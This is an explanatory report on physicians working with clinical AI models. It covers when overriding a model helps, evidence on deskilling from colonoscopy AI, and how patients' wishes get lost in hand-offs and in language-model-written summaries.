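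Even an ideal pairing of physician and model is limited when the two share information. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows mathematically that a person and an AI together can outperform each of them alone only if the AI's ability falls within a certain range, which narrows as their information overlaps more. Outside medicine, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) report in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* that their AI scored 68.9% and that people were right where it was wrong on just 8.9% of the questions. Even with perfect judgement about when to step in, people could have corrected only about 29% of its errors. Handing decisions to people according to confidence raised the score to 69.3%.

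### Clinical evidence since 2025

A 2025 review by Liu and colleagues covered 52 studies of clinicians working with AI. According to Medical Economics, it concluded that the teams did no better than the AI alone, or than whichever of the two was stronger alone. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* adds that AI generally improved the clinicians' performance. The review's conclusion is weaker than the claim in the JAMA essay, because a team that fails to outperform the AI may have matched it. If so, removing the physician would save time but not make decisions more accurate.

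*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) addresses the prompting problem in the first GPT-4 trial. Seventy physicians worked on the same six cases with a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its analysis with the physician's and criticise both. One group pasted in the case and saw the AI's opinion before answering. The other answered first, pasted in the case with those answers, and could then revise them.

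| Trial | Physicians without AI | Physicians with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, diagnosis (median) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Second GPT-4 trial, management (mean) | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI first (mean) | 75% | 85% | 87% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI second (mean) | 75% | 82% | 87% |

The AI alone scored highest, whether by the abstract's figure of 90% or the median of 89.5%, but its lead over the assisted physicians was not statistically significant. The trial had only 30 answers from the AI alone, too few to rule out a modest difference. The gap was much smaller than in 2024, which suggests that a good part of the earlier shortfall came from how physicians used the model rather than from stubbornness.

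When physicians answered first and then saw the AI's opinion, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. The AI helped more often than it hurt, but these counts aren't *w* and *c*, because they compare the physicians with their own first answers. Working out *w* and *c* would require knowing whether the AI was right in each case.

The formula also leaves out a problem seen in the trial, where the physician's answers apparently influenced the AI even though it was instructed to disregard them. The AI's list of diagnoses was supposed to be independent, but in a sample of cases where the physician answered first, it included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time. When the AI went first, this happened in 3% of cases. A model that copies a physician's mistake can't help correct it, so *a* may depend on who goes first.

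Some studies do find that a clinician and a model together outperform either alone. UCSF CODEX's *Editor's Pick* describes one in which combining a clinician's diagnoses with a language model's was more accurate than using either set alone. Combining two separate lists of diagnoses differs from letting the physician overrule the model, though, because neither party has the last word.

In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations* (2026), 30 healthcare professionals rated the medical validity of explanations about end-of-life care. An estimated 85.4% of ratings for AI drafts that a physician had revised were 4 or higher, compared with 64.6% for physicians' own explanations and 53.3% for the AI's unrevised ones. The study used written scenarios and measured only ratings. A physician revising a text can fix one sentence and keep the rest,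 whereas overriding a diagnosis usually means replacing all of it. The 2024 meta-analysis also found better results for pairs that created something than for pairs that made a decision.

### What is missing from real patients' care

The three GPT-4 trials used written cases, and the end-of-life study used written scenarios. Agarwal's experiment used the records of past patients, so the answers could not affect their care. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review of 140 studies, found that most measured short-term performance on a task rather than patient outcomes.

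The study of 461 online visits that Emanuel and Baker-Butler cite comes closest to a comparison in real care. The physicians may not have read the AI's advice, so it is hard to say whether they were overriding it or working without it.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed 389 radiologists at one health system as they read 117,063 scans for blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings in the first year after it arrived and 12% by the second. They may have learned which flags to trust, which would lower *c* and improve the pair's accuracy, or they may have stopped checking, which would lower *w* and reduce accuracy. The rejection rate would fall in either case, so it can't be used alone to tell whether accuracy improved.

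Follow-up scans can help show whether the radiologist or the AI was right, but only 3.8% of the patients scanned with AI had a follow-up scan within 30 days. When a radiologist had diagnosed a clot and the AI had not, both found no clot on 54% of the follow-up scans. The radiologist may have been wrong the first time, or the clot may have cleared by then. Death rates stayed about the same after the AI was introduced, but this doesn't show how patients would have done with the AI alone.

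For a hospital that must keep a physician in charge, the more useful comparison is between physicians with and without the model. Most evidence from this comparison favours using the model. Removing the physician's veto is a separate decision that requires evidence from real patients, and there is very little of it.

### Stronger models

Newer models have overtaken GPT-4. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, compared language models' second opinions on difficult published cases and found that GPT-5.6-Sol did best on every part of the evaluation. They did not examine how physicians would use those opinions. Tests like this, which don't involve physicians, can update *a* but not *c* or *w*.

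Both could change in either direction. Physicians who see a model succeed may override fewer of its correct recommendations, which would lower *c*, but they may also become worse at catching its errors. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) found signs in seven clinical case studies of a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. But a better model might make few reasoning mistakes and fail mainly when the record is wrong or incomplete. A physician in the room could be well placed to catch those failures, so *w* might rise.

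The more accurate the model, the fewer mistaken overrides a physician can make before the pair does worse than the model alone. If the model is right 99% of the time and the physician corrects 40% of its errors, that limit is about one in every 250 correct recommendations. None of the three GPT-4 trials measured how often physicians override correct recommendations.

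## Whether using models weakens the judgement that overriding needs

A physician who corrects 40% of a model's errors this year may correct fewer after five years of working with it. The worry is that when software takes over a task, such as spotting polyps during a colonoscopy, the physician gets less practice and less feedback, because the software has often marked the polyp before the physician could find or miss it. The physician would then become less accurate when working alone. They would also catch fewer of the software's errors, since noticing an error takes much the same skill as doing the task.

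A modest loss of skill could make overriding harmful. Suppose a physician doubts 60% of a model's wrong recommendations and finds the right answer for 70% of those. The physician then corrects 42% of the model's errors. If the model is right 90% of the time and the physician wrongly overrides 3% of its correct recommendations, the two together are right in 91.5% of cases. If the physician's rates of doubting errors and finding the right answer both fall by 20 points, to 40% and 50%, the physician corrects only 20% of the errors. Together they are now right in 89.3% of cases, slightly worse than the model alone. The danger is greater when physicians lose skill but remain confident, because those who know their skill has faded may override less often.

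An endoscopist who has done 2,000 colonoscopies may lose some of their skill at finding polyps unaided, while a trainee who has always had AI draw a box around each polyp may never learn to do it. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, warns that trainees who learn with AI may lack the competence to recognise when it is wrong, though the review found no direct evidence of deskilling in sonography. The Hospitalist's *Curriculum and educational implications of AI* adds that a learner without a proper grounding doesn't know that an error has happened. Researchers can detect a lost skill by testing the same people before and after they start using AI, but trainees who have always used it have to be compared with people who trained without it.

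### The fall in detection at four Polish clinics

The best-known evidence of a loss of skill comes from Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They studied 19 endoscopists, with an average of almost 28 years' experience, at four Polish clinics that introduced polyp-detection software in late 2021. From then on, a random schedule automatically turned the software on for some days and off for others.

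The study's main measure was the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) or a cancer. In the three months before the software arrived, the rate was 28.4% (226 of 795 patients). In the three months after, it was 22.4% (145 of 648) on days when the software was off and 25.3% (186 of 734) with the software on.

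The unadjusted fall in unaided detection is

226/795 − 145/648 = 0.284 − 0.224 = 0.060,

or about 6 percentage points. Its standard error is

√(0.284 × 0.716/795 + 0.224 × 0.776/648) = 0.023.

The 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors either way, runs from about 1.6 to 10.5 points. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the fall, but the true fall could be small or very large. This calculation treats the colonoscopies as independent, although the same 19 people performed them all. Budzyń and colleagues also fitted a model that allowed for differences between endoscopists and for the patients' age and sex. It gave a similar result, with the odds of finding an adenoma 31% lower after the software arrived.

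Detection fell at all four clinics, and only four endoscopists improved. The largest drops were at the two clinics that had started with the highest rates. In UCSF CODEX's *AI exposure and clinicians deskilling in colonoscopy*, the gastroenterologist Shazia Siddique takes this to mean that the best performers are at the greatest risk. But a clinic that has an unusually good three months will tend to have a more ordinary three months next, with or without AI. This effect, which Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge as a possibility, could explain why detection fell further at some clinics than at others, but not why the average fell.

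The growths the endoscopists missed appear to have been small. They found the same number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy before and after they started using the model, and they found cancer in six patients before and eight after. Siddique finds this reassuring, since large growths are easier to see.

### Patients, workload and effort

The median age of patients was 62 in the first period and 59 in the second. Endoscopists found an adenoma in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8% of younger ones, so the older group's share would have had to drop by almost 30 percentage points to explain the whole fall in detection. A drop that large is very unlikely given the median ages. The second period also had more men, which should have raised detection. However, the reason for the colonoscopy was not recorded for more than a third of patients, so no statistical adjustment can correct for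 differences in those patients' reasons.

The clinics were also much busier. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggests that tired or hurried endoscopists may have missed more growths. The study had no data on how long they spent inspecting the bowel, which would help to test this. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, also considers this omission important.

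The detection rate with the software switched on gives some support to these explanations. It was 25.3%, about 3 points above the unaided rate in the same months but about 3 points below the unaided rate before the software arrived. Either difference could be due to chance. If the software helps, detection with it should exceed the old unaided rate, unless something else had changed at the clinics. The patients or the workload could have changed, but so could the endoscopists themselves, who still have to steer the camera and search the bowel when the software is on.

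Yuichi Mori, the study's senior author, notes in The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists* that many trials have found AI improves detection compared with endoscopists working unaided. He suggests the trials may have overstated the benefit if those endoscopists used AI for their other patients. Zhou replies that one would need to check each trial's design to know.

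Even if the software did cause the fall, the endoscopists may not have lost any skill. Osmani doubts that someone with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that the endoscopists may have changed their habits instead. They may have come to expect a box on the screen and searched less actively on days without one. In an experiment that Budzyń and colleagues cite, endoscopists' eyes travelled less across the screen when they used AI. Although the cause makes no difference to a patient whose adenoma is missed, it matters to a hospital because a reminder or a change of routine might restore effort quickly, while a lost skill takes practice to rebuild.

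Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter about the Polish study, offer a more favourable interpretation, which they call skill reallocation. When software reliably watches for polyps, endoscopists may spend less effort on that and more on exposing the whole lining of the bowel or deciding what to do about what they find. They say this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills needed when the software is absent or misleading. The argument is reasonable, but the study has no data showing that the endoscopists got better at anything else. An endoscopist who has stopped watching for polyps is also less able to notice one that the software missed.

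### Norway and Japan

Two longer studies found no such fall. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The study measured the share of colonoscopies in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, a measure that doesn't require a laboratory to confirm what the polyp was.

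| Endoscopists | Unaided, before AI | With AI | Unaided, after first using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced (adenomas) | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 inexperienced (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Among the experienced Norwegians, unaided detection fell by 1.1 percentage points. The same calculation as for Poland gives an interval from a rise of about 2.7 points to a fall of about 4.9. This is evidence against a fall as large as 6 points, but a smaller one remains possible. The measure also excludes polyps under 5 millimetres. If the adenomas the Polish endoscopists missed were mostly tiny, the Norwegians could have missed similar ones without changing this measure.

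Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Norwegians had stopped using AI by the final phase, while the Poles were still using it on other days. A harmful habit might disappear once the software is gone, which would fit lower effort better than lost skill. Hospitals that buy such software usually intend to keep it, so the Polish situation is more relevant to most of them. AI also didn't help the experienced Norwegians find more polyps, so they may never have relied on it enough for its removal to affect them.

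The results for the inexperienced endoscopists are harder to interpret. They seemed to improve, but most of the improvement disappeared once the analysis adjusted for differences between endoscopists. The three with the lowest detection rates at the start each performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final phase, which raised the group's average. All seven were also still learning, and two years of ordinary learning could hide some harm caused by the software.

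*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) covers one Japanese hospital from 2021 to 2023. The hospital had installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms and divided patients equally between rooms with and without it. The researchers compared 2,356 patients examined with AI and 2,356 similar patients examined without it. They plotted each group's learning curve with a running total, which reveals a gradual change sooner than comparing yearly averages. In the rooms without AI, endoscopists who had started with a detection rate of at least 25% improved over time, and the others showed no significant change.

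These endoscopists kept using AI throughout, as the Poles did and the Norwegians did not, and they used it for much longer than three months. But all of them had access to AI, so nobody knows whether they would have improved faster without it.

A detection rate can also stay the same while endoscopists miss more of what matters, because a patient with one tiny adenoma counts as much as a patient with a large one. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese data, points out that endoscopists in the rooms without AI found larger adenomas more often and invasive cancers more than twice as often. The letter suggests that AI distracts endoscopists with trivial growths. That deserves a proper test, but a twofold difference in cancers is surprising if large growths are easy to see. The patients in the two kinds of room may have differed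 in ways the matching didn't capture.

Together, the colonoscopy studies make it plausible that endoscopists' unaided detection drops temporarily after they use AI, but a rapid, lasting loss of skill unlikely. None of the studies randomly assigned endoscopists to work with or without AI for months, which would settle the question.

### Trainees who learn with AI

There is even less evidence that trainees who use AI will never learn to do the work themselves, and some evidence suggests the opposite. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared six endoscopists in Kraków, three who had trained with AI and three who had trained without it. Each had completed at least 500 supervised colonoscopies, and the study examined the first 1,000 that each then performed independently, all without AI. Those who had trained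 with AI found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the others. The AI-trained group also found more of the flat growths that are hardest to see (12.5% against 7.1%).

One proposed explanation is that the trainees learned from frequent alerts to inspect the bowel more slowly. Their inspections took about nine minutes instead of eight, although times were missing for 38% of patients. The same AI product may therefore have encouraged a good habit in Kraków and a bad one at the other Polish clinics.

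The study included six thousand patients but compared only three endoscopists with three others, so its result is less certain than the number of patients suggests. Even if all three AI-trained endoscopists had outperformed all three of the others, that would happen by chance one time in 20, because there are 20 ways to choose three people out of six. The study was also retrospective, so the two groups may have differed in talent or teachers from the start.

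Studies in radiology are smaller still. Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues (2025), in *Upskilling or deskilling?*, asked eight radiology residents in Brescia to score the severity of COVID-19 pneumonia on 150 chest X-rays. They scored 50 without AI, 50 with AI available on request and 50 with its scores always in view. With AI, the residents made smaller errors and agreed more with one another. Some of that agreement is expected, since people who see the same suggested score tend to give similar ones. The residents also resisted the AI's suggestions when its error was larger than experts considered acceptable.

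That last result is encouraging for overriding, but the study tested residents while they had the AI, so it can't show what they had learned from it or what they would do after years of using it. A randomised study described in the review *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* comes closer to measuring learning. Twelve residents learned to classify breast ultrasound images by studying alone, with software or with an expert. Their average scores afterwards were 38 for studying alone, 52 for studying with software and 54 for studying with an expert. *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Education* describes two studies of students reading X-rays. Training with AI helped students find hip fractures in the first study but made no significant difference for chest X-rays in the second. Students had 100 practice cases in the first study and only 15 in the second.

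The software in these teaching studies was meant to help people learn. A resident on a busy ward may use the same software to finish sooner, and could learn much less from it.

### A randomised test outside medicine

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence about cause and effect, though not about physicians. In three experiments, 1,222 American adults solved fraction problems or answered reading questions. Half or slightly more had a chatbot, GPT-5, which already had the solutions to the fraction problems and would give them on request. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and gave everyone three more problems.

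| Experiment | Solved unaided: after AI | Solved unaided: never had AI | Skipped: after AI | Skipped: never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect, because it excluded people who solved too few of the early problems, and weak participants with a chatbot could pass by copying its answers. The second experiment corrected this by testing everyone before the chatbot appeared. The gap shrank to 6 points, and the difference in skipped problems could have been due to chance.

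In the second experiment, 61% of the participants with the chatbot said they had mainly asked it for answers. This group later solved 65% of the problems alone. Those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, about the same as people who never had a chatbot. Participants chose how to use the chatbot, so those who asked for hints may have done better because they were more motivated.

The participants would not have forgotten how to add fractions in 15 minutes, so they had either missed some useful practice or become less willing to try. Both could happen to endoscopists within three months. But the participants earned the same whether their answers were right or wrong, whereas a physician has a patient's welfare to consider. The researchers also tested people immediately, so the effect may have worn off by the next day.

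### The comparison with open surgery

*Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) reported in November that hospital leaders at a *Newsweek* health summit in New York disagreed about how much this matters. Eric Poon, chief health information officer at Duke Health, asked what would happen to clinicians once AI could diagnose difficult cases more accurately and cheaply than they can. "When the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable," he said, and hospitals have to decide which skills physicians need to keep.

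Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and executive at the MetroHealth System, had a similar worry when younger surgeons began to train in keyhole and robotic surgery. He feared they wouldn't know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen or 20 years later, he said, "they don't need to open the belly", because surgeons can now deal with many of those complications without open surgery.

Chehade was recalling his own experience and gave no figures on how patients fared in the years between. His comparison is still a good argument against the idea that physicians must preserve every old skill, because few people would want a hospital to keep surgeons practising an operation that patients no longer need.

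Chehade's example of keyhole surgery applies less well to overriding. A keyhole surgeon still performs the operation, sees the bleeding and has to stop it, so one set of skills has replaced another. A physician who supervises a diagnostic model still needs the old skill to tell when the model is wrong. The example would apply if models became so reliable that nobody needed to correct them, or if something other than a physician could catch their errors. Emanuel and colleagues expect models to become that reliable for some tasks. The loss of skill would then matter mainly during a power cut or a cyberattack, which hospitals would need to plan for. Until then, hospitals are relying on physicians to keep a skill that they may no longer practise in their daily work.

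### What hospitals and medical schools are doing

Some hospitals are adopting safeguards to preserve physicians' skills and independent judgement, according to Diaz (2026) in *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma*. Banner Health, an American hospital system, scrutinises each AI tool before trainees can use it, Dyrda (2026) reports in *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine*.

Medical schools have mostly changed how students practise. At Johns Hopkins, students work through AI-generated cases and then defend their diagnoses in a dialogue with the tool, according to UW School of Medicine and Public Health's *Questions on AI in education* (2026). Students at the University of Virginia use AI alongside traditional resources to develop possible diagnoses and treatment plans. ICT&health's *Experts warn* describes a proposed exercise closer to overriding, in which learners receive deliberately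 flawed AI answers and must accept, change or reject each part using primary evidence.

Educators haven't settled when students should start using AI. In Healthcare Innovation's *How Are Medical School Execs Thinking About Incorporating AI?*, Schaye, of NYU's medical school, argues that people need to develop enough "human-alone skill" before combining it with AI. This makes sense if early use prevents learning, but the trainees in Kraków used AI from the start of their practical training and later did well without it.

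For physicians who have finished training, the most common suggestion is regular practice with the software off. Siddique recommends it, as do van de Sande and colleagues, who also suggest that hospitals audit performance with and without AI separately. The audits are a good idea whether or not deskilling is real, because a hospital that records only assisted results can't detect a decline in unaided performance.

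There is less reason to be confident that practising without AI preserves skill. After AI was introduced, the Polish endoscopists still did 648 of their 1,382 colonoscopies (47%) without it, and their detection rate fell in those procedures. The Japanese endoscopists also divided their work between rooms with and without AI, but they maintained their detection rate. If the Polish result is genuine, time without the software doesn't seem to be enough by itself. Practice might work better if someone told endoscopists what they had missed, which neither schedule was designed to do. No trial appears to have tested whether AI-off sessions, or the new exercises in medical schools, preserve the ability to catch a model's errors.

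### Overriding after long use

The studies of experienced endoscopists measured what they found with the software off, but overriding happens with it on. The ability to find polyps unaided and the ability to override the software could change separately. An endoscopist who searches carelessly without AI might still dismiss a false alarm correctly, and one who finds polyps well alone might stop looking once the software has marked one. Experiments on accepting wrong advice do test physicians with the software on, but over hours or days rather than years.

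No study seems to have measured how well physicians override models after using them for a long time. In the closest study, by Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, radiologists rejected far fewer of the AI's findings by the second year. The rejection rate alone isn't enough to tell whether their judgement got better or worse.

A hospital group could test whether using a tool weakens physicians' judgement by introducing the tool to a randomly chosen half of them now and the other half a year later. At the end of the year, both groups would judge the same past cases with the tool's advice, some of it wrong. If the physicians with a year's experience of the tool corrected fewer of the wrong recommendations than those just starting, long use would be the likely cause. The hospitals would also need to count how many correct recommendations each group rejected, since fewer mistaken overrides could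 make up for the missed errors.

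## How a patient's preferences get lost in hand-offs and in models

Even a physician whose judgement hasn't declined can't override a recommendation on a patient's behalf without knowing what the patient wants. In a hospital, the clinician who hears the patient's wishes is often not the one who receives the recommendation. The wishes have to pass through notes, summaries and conversations, and they can get lost on the way, as the story of an invented patient, Ruth, illustrates.

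### One wish over one night

Ruth is 79 and has severe emphysema. Last year she spent three weeks on a ventilator, and she has told her daughter that she would rather die than go through it again. On Monday afternoon she comes to the hospital with pneumonia. She tells the admitting physician that she wants antibiotics and oxygen but no intensive care. The physician types this into the free text of the admission note but leaves the default order for full treatment in place, meaning to come back to it later.

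A language model drafts a summary for the night team. It covers the patient's pneumonia, antibiotics, oxygen and pending blood test, but leaves out a preference the patient had expressed. The day physician reads the summary, finds no mistakes and signs it.

At two in the morning, Ruth's oxygen level drops. Another model, which uses vital signs, laboratory results and orders but no free text, recommends a transfer to intensive care. The night physician, who has never met Ruth and has dozens of other patients to cover, accepts the recommendation. By now Ruth is too breathless and confused to object. The intensive-care team that takes over in the morning sees from her record that she is on a ventilator and has an order for full treatment.

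| Point in the stay | What happens to the wish | Who could have rescued it |
|---|---|---|
| Admission | It goes into free text, while the order says the opposite | The admitting physician, by changing the order |
| Evening hand-off | The summary omits it | The day physician, by adding it, or the night physician, by reading the admission note |
| Recommendation | The model doesn't have it | The hospital, when it chose the model's inputs |
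| Acceptance | The night physician doesn't know about it | The night physician, by asking Ruth or her daughter and then overriding, or a nurse who had heard the wish, by speaking up |
| Next morning | The record suggests that Ruth wanted intensive care | The intensive-care physician, by calling the daughter |

Only the night physician received the model's recommendation, but the others could have told the physician why to override it. The model may well have been right that intensive care gave Ruth the best chance of survival, but its advice also rested on the value judgement that survival mattered most. The case would appear in the hospital's statistics as an accepted recommendation, so anyone reviewing overrides would miss it.

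### What hand-offs transmit

The best-known structured hand-off is I-PASS, which stands for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situational awareness and synthesis by the receiver. The patient summary covers the events that led to admission, the course of the stay, the current assessment and the plan, according to *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic*. None of the five elements is specifically for the patient's preferences. The day physician could have mentioned Ruth's wish under situational awareness, as something to know if her breathing got worse, but would have had to think of it. In the final step, the receiver repeats the information back, which catches mishearings but not omissions.

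When hospitals first introduced I-PASS among physicians in training, medical errors fell by 23% and preventable adverse events by 30%, according to *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital*. The same paper cites research in which perceptions of care and comfort at the end of life also improved. That finding is closer to Ruth's problem, but care can be perceived as good without matching the patient's wishes.

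Better hand-offs don't reliably lead to better outcomes. Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues examined 705 written hand-offs in *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (2022). Eighteen months after the I-PASS programme began, eight of the nine hand-off elements it targeted had improved, but readmissions and complications had not changed significantly. Allen-Dicker, Kerwin and colleagues reviewed 42 studies of attempts to improve hand-offs between hospital physicians in *Physician inpatient handoffs* (2024). Adverse events fell significantly in 3 of the 16 studies that measured them, and medical errors in 3 of 7. None of the four studies that measured mortality found an improvement. Only six of the 42 studies were randomised trials, and few measured patients' experience.

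Most of this research concerns physicians in training. In *Assessment of Care Handoffs Among Hospitalist Physicians and 30-Day Mortality*, Farid, Tsugawa and Jena (2021) studied hospitalists, fully trained physicians who specialise in hospital care and usually work several days in a row. They analysed nearly 600,000 hospital stays under Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people. They compared patients admitted one or two days before the end of a physician's run of shifts, who therefore probably changed physicians, with patients admitted six or seven days before it. In both groups, 10.6% died within 30 days.

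Among the sickest quarter of patients, 27.8% of those likely to change physicians died, compared with 26.8% of the others. This result was exploratory, and in the healthiest quarter the difference was much smaller and in the opposite direction. The billing data didn't record hand-offs directly. Stays in the first group were 64% more likely to involve two hospitalists, but some patients in the second group must have changed physicians too. That would make the effect of a hand-off look smaller than it is.

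For Ruth, though, mortality is the wrong measure. If intensive care keeps her alive for 30 days against her wishes, she counts as a success. A hand-off that lost every patient's refusal of intensive care might even lower the death rate. The mortality findings are therefore reassuring about safety, but they don't show whether clinicians pass on patients' wishes.

Patients can sometimes correct the record themselves, if they know whom to tell. *Inpatient Understanding of Care* (To, Barkoudah and colleagues) surveyed 173 patients at two urban hospitals, starting in February 2020. Of these, 59% didn't know who their main doctor was, and 22% said they got conflicting information at least sometimes, most often from their main team and a consulting doctor. Hand-offs may not be the main cause, because patients who had changed units more times were more likely to know their main doctor. The survey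 was small and took place as the start of the COVID-19 pandemic disrupted hospitals.

### Treatment that conflicts with recorded wishes

The record is often wrong or incomplete before any hand-off. *Discussing patient preferences for levels of life-sustaining treatment* cites a Canadian study of hospital patients, most of them over 80, in which only 30% of patients' stated wishes matched their medical records.

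When clinicians do write down a patient's wishes, they put them in many different places. *Classification of Documented Goals of Care Among Hospitalized Patients* examined the records of 109 hospital patients at high risk of dying and found 338 conversations about the goals of care. About 35% were in notes meant for planning future care, 25% in daily progress notes and 14% in consultants' notes. A night physician with only a few minutes to read the record could easily miss the relevant conversation.

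American patients with a serious illness can turn their wishes into signed medical orders on a form called a POLST (Physician Orders for Life-Sustaining Treatment). A 2020 JAMA study by Lee, Brumback, Sathitratanacheewin and colleagues looked at patients with these forms who went into hospital in the last six months of their lives. Of those whose forms limited treatment, 38% received intensive care that potentially conflicted with the form, or 18% if only conflicting life-sustaining treatments are counted. VITAS, a hospice company, reports on its page *Advance Care Planning, Hospital Readmissions* that the 38% figure was 30% among patients who had asked for comfort care only and 41% among those who had asked for limited treatment.

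The patients may have wanted some of that care by then. Lee says in the University of Washington's *Signed orders help patients avoid unwanted ICU care* that patients and families may change their minds as circumstances change, but that many of these cases were failures of the system. The form may be missing from the electronic record, or nobody may tell the hospital that it exists. Ruth might have changed her mind too, so if the night physician had known of her refusal, the right response would have been to ask her again while she could still answer, not simply to reject the transfer.

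The forms do seem to have an effect, because patients whose forms limited treatment went to intensive care less often than those whose forms asked for full treatment. The study also left out patients who stayed out of hospital, possibly because of their forms. *Advance directives and end-of-life decision-making in the ICU* has a similar limitation, because it covers patients with written directives who died in intensive care. Of 43 who had refused life-sustaining measures, 77% were on a ventilator and on drugs to support their blood pressure in their last 24 hours. That figure is high, but it leaves out anyone whose directive had kept them out of intensive care.

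*Measuring Goal-Concordant Care Using Electronic Clinical Notes* covers a wider range of care. The researchers divided patients' care into 398 periods between conversations about goals and compared the treatment in each period with the documented goal. Treatment matched the goal in 50% of periods and conflicted with it in 19%. The researchers couldn't tell whether it matched in the other 32%, so the true share that conflicted could be from 19% to about half.

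Conflict occurred in 35% of periods when the goal was to maintain or improve function, compared with 22% when the goal was comfort and 19% when it was a longer life. Some of this conflict may be disagreement about what the notes meant. In the study that classified goals, two readers agreed on 90% of the comfort goals but only 72% of the goals about function. The same ambiguity affects any clinician or model that has to act on such a note.

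Clinicians generally follow preferences they know about, according to earlier research cited in *Relationship of POLST to Hospitalization and ICU Care Among Nursing Home Residents*. If that is right, most failures happen because the patient's wishes never reached the person deciding, as in Ruth's case, rather than because a physician knew them and disregarded them.

### Hand-off notes written by language models

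Hospitals now use language models to write some of the summaries that the next clinician relies on. Hartman, Zhang and colleagues built a system that writes the note an emergency department sends to the ward with a patient (*Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, 2024). Three emergency physicians compared its notes with physicians' notes for 50 patients. The model's notes averaged 4.04 out of 5 for usefulness, and the physicians' averaged 4.36. In 13 of 150 ratings of the model's notes (8.7%), a reviewer thought that missing information could lead to a serious but not life-threatening safety problem, while no reviewer thought this of a physician's note.

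The note's template has sections for the history, possible diagnoses, immediate plans, events in the emergency department, where the patient is going, test results, vital signs and medications, but none specifically for the patient's wishes. Physicians at the hospital used the same template, so this gap existed before the model.

Other researchers have also found that AI summaries often omit information. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026) collected ten physicians' comments on 147 summaries by a tool in Epic's health records. The comments included 46 complaints of missing information and 5 of invented or wrong information. One summary didn't mention that a patient was being assessed for a kidney transplant, although a note the tool had summarised did. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting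 emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 summarise 100 emergency visits, and 47% of the summaries omitted clinically relevant information.

Both studies used GPT-4, and the Epic tool could process so little text that it sometimes covered only two notes. But newer models also leave things out. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro summarise 25 hospital stays, used software to search for omissions, and asked two clinicians to judge what it found. On average, at least one clinician confirmed 5.6 meaningful omissions per summary, and both confirmed 2.8. The true number could be higher, because the clinicians judged only the ten most likely omissions in each summary, or lower, because the researchers included no false examples to test whether the clinicians were too ready to agree.

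These figures cover missing facts of every kind. Kahl's feedback categories don't include patients' wishes, and Hartman's reviewers graded overall completeness, so the figures can't be used to estimate how often a model omits a patient's refusal of intensive care.

Patients' wishes may be at particular risk of being lost because of how these systems learn. Hartman's system learned from past hand-off notes which sentences are likely to contribute to a note, and it selects sentences on that basis. Lin's software for finding omissions learned what is important from clinicians' summaries. If physicians seldom include wishes in these notes and summaries, Hartman's system would learn to leave them out, and Lin's would learn not to flag their absence. This is an inference from how the systems work. Researchers could test it by adding wishes to past patients' records and counting how many appear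 in the resulting notes.

Requiring a clinician to check each note works better against invented facts than against missing ones. *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (2026) describes a project at several hospitals in which a nurse must verify every hand-off note that a model drafts. The nurse can check each statement against the chart, but has to read the whole chart to find an omission, which is the work the draft was supposed to save. The physician who signed Ruth's summary did check it, but the summary was incomplete even though everything in it was true.

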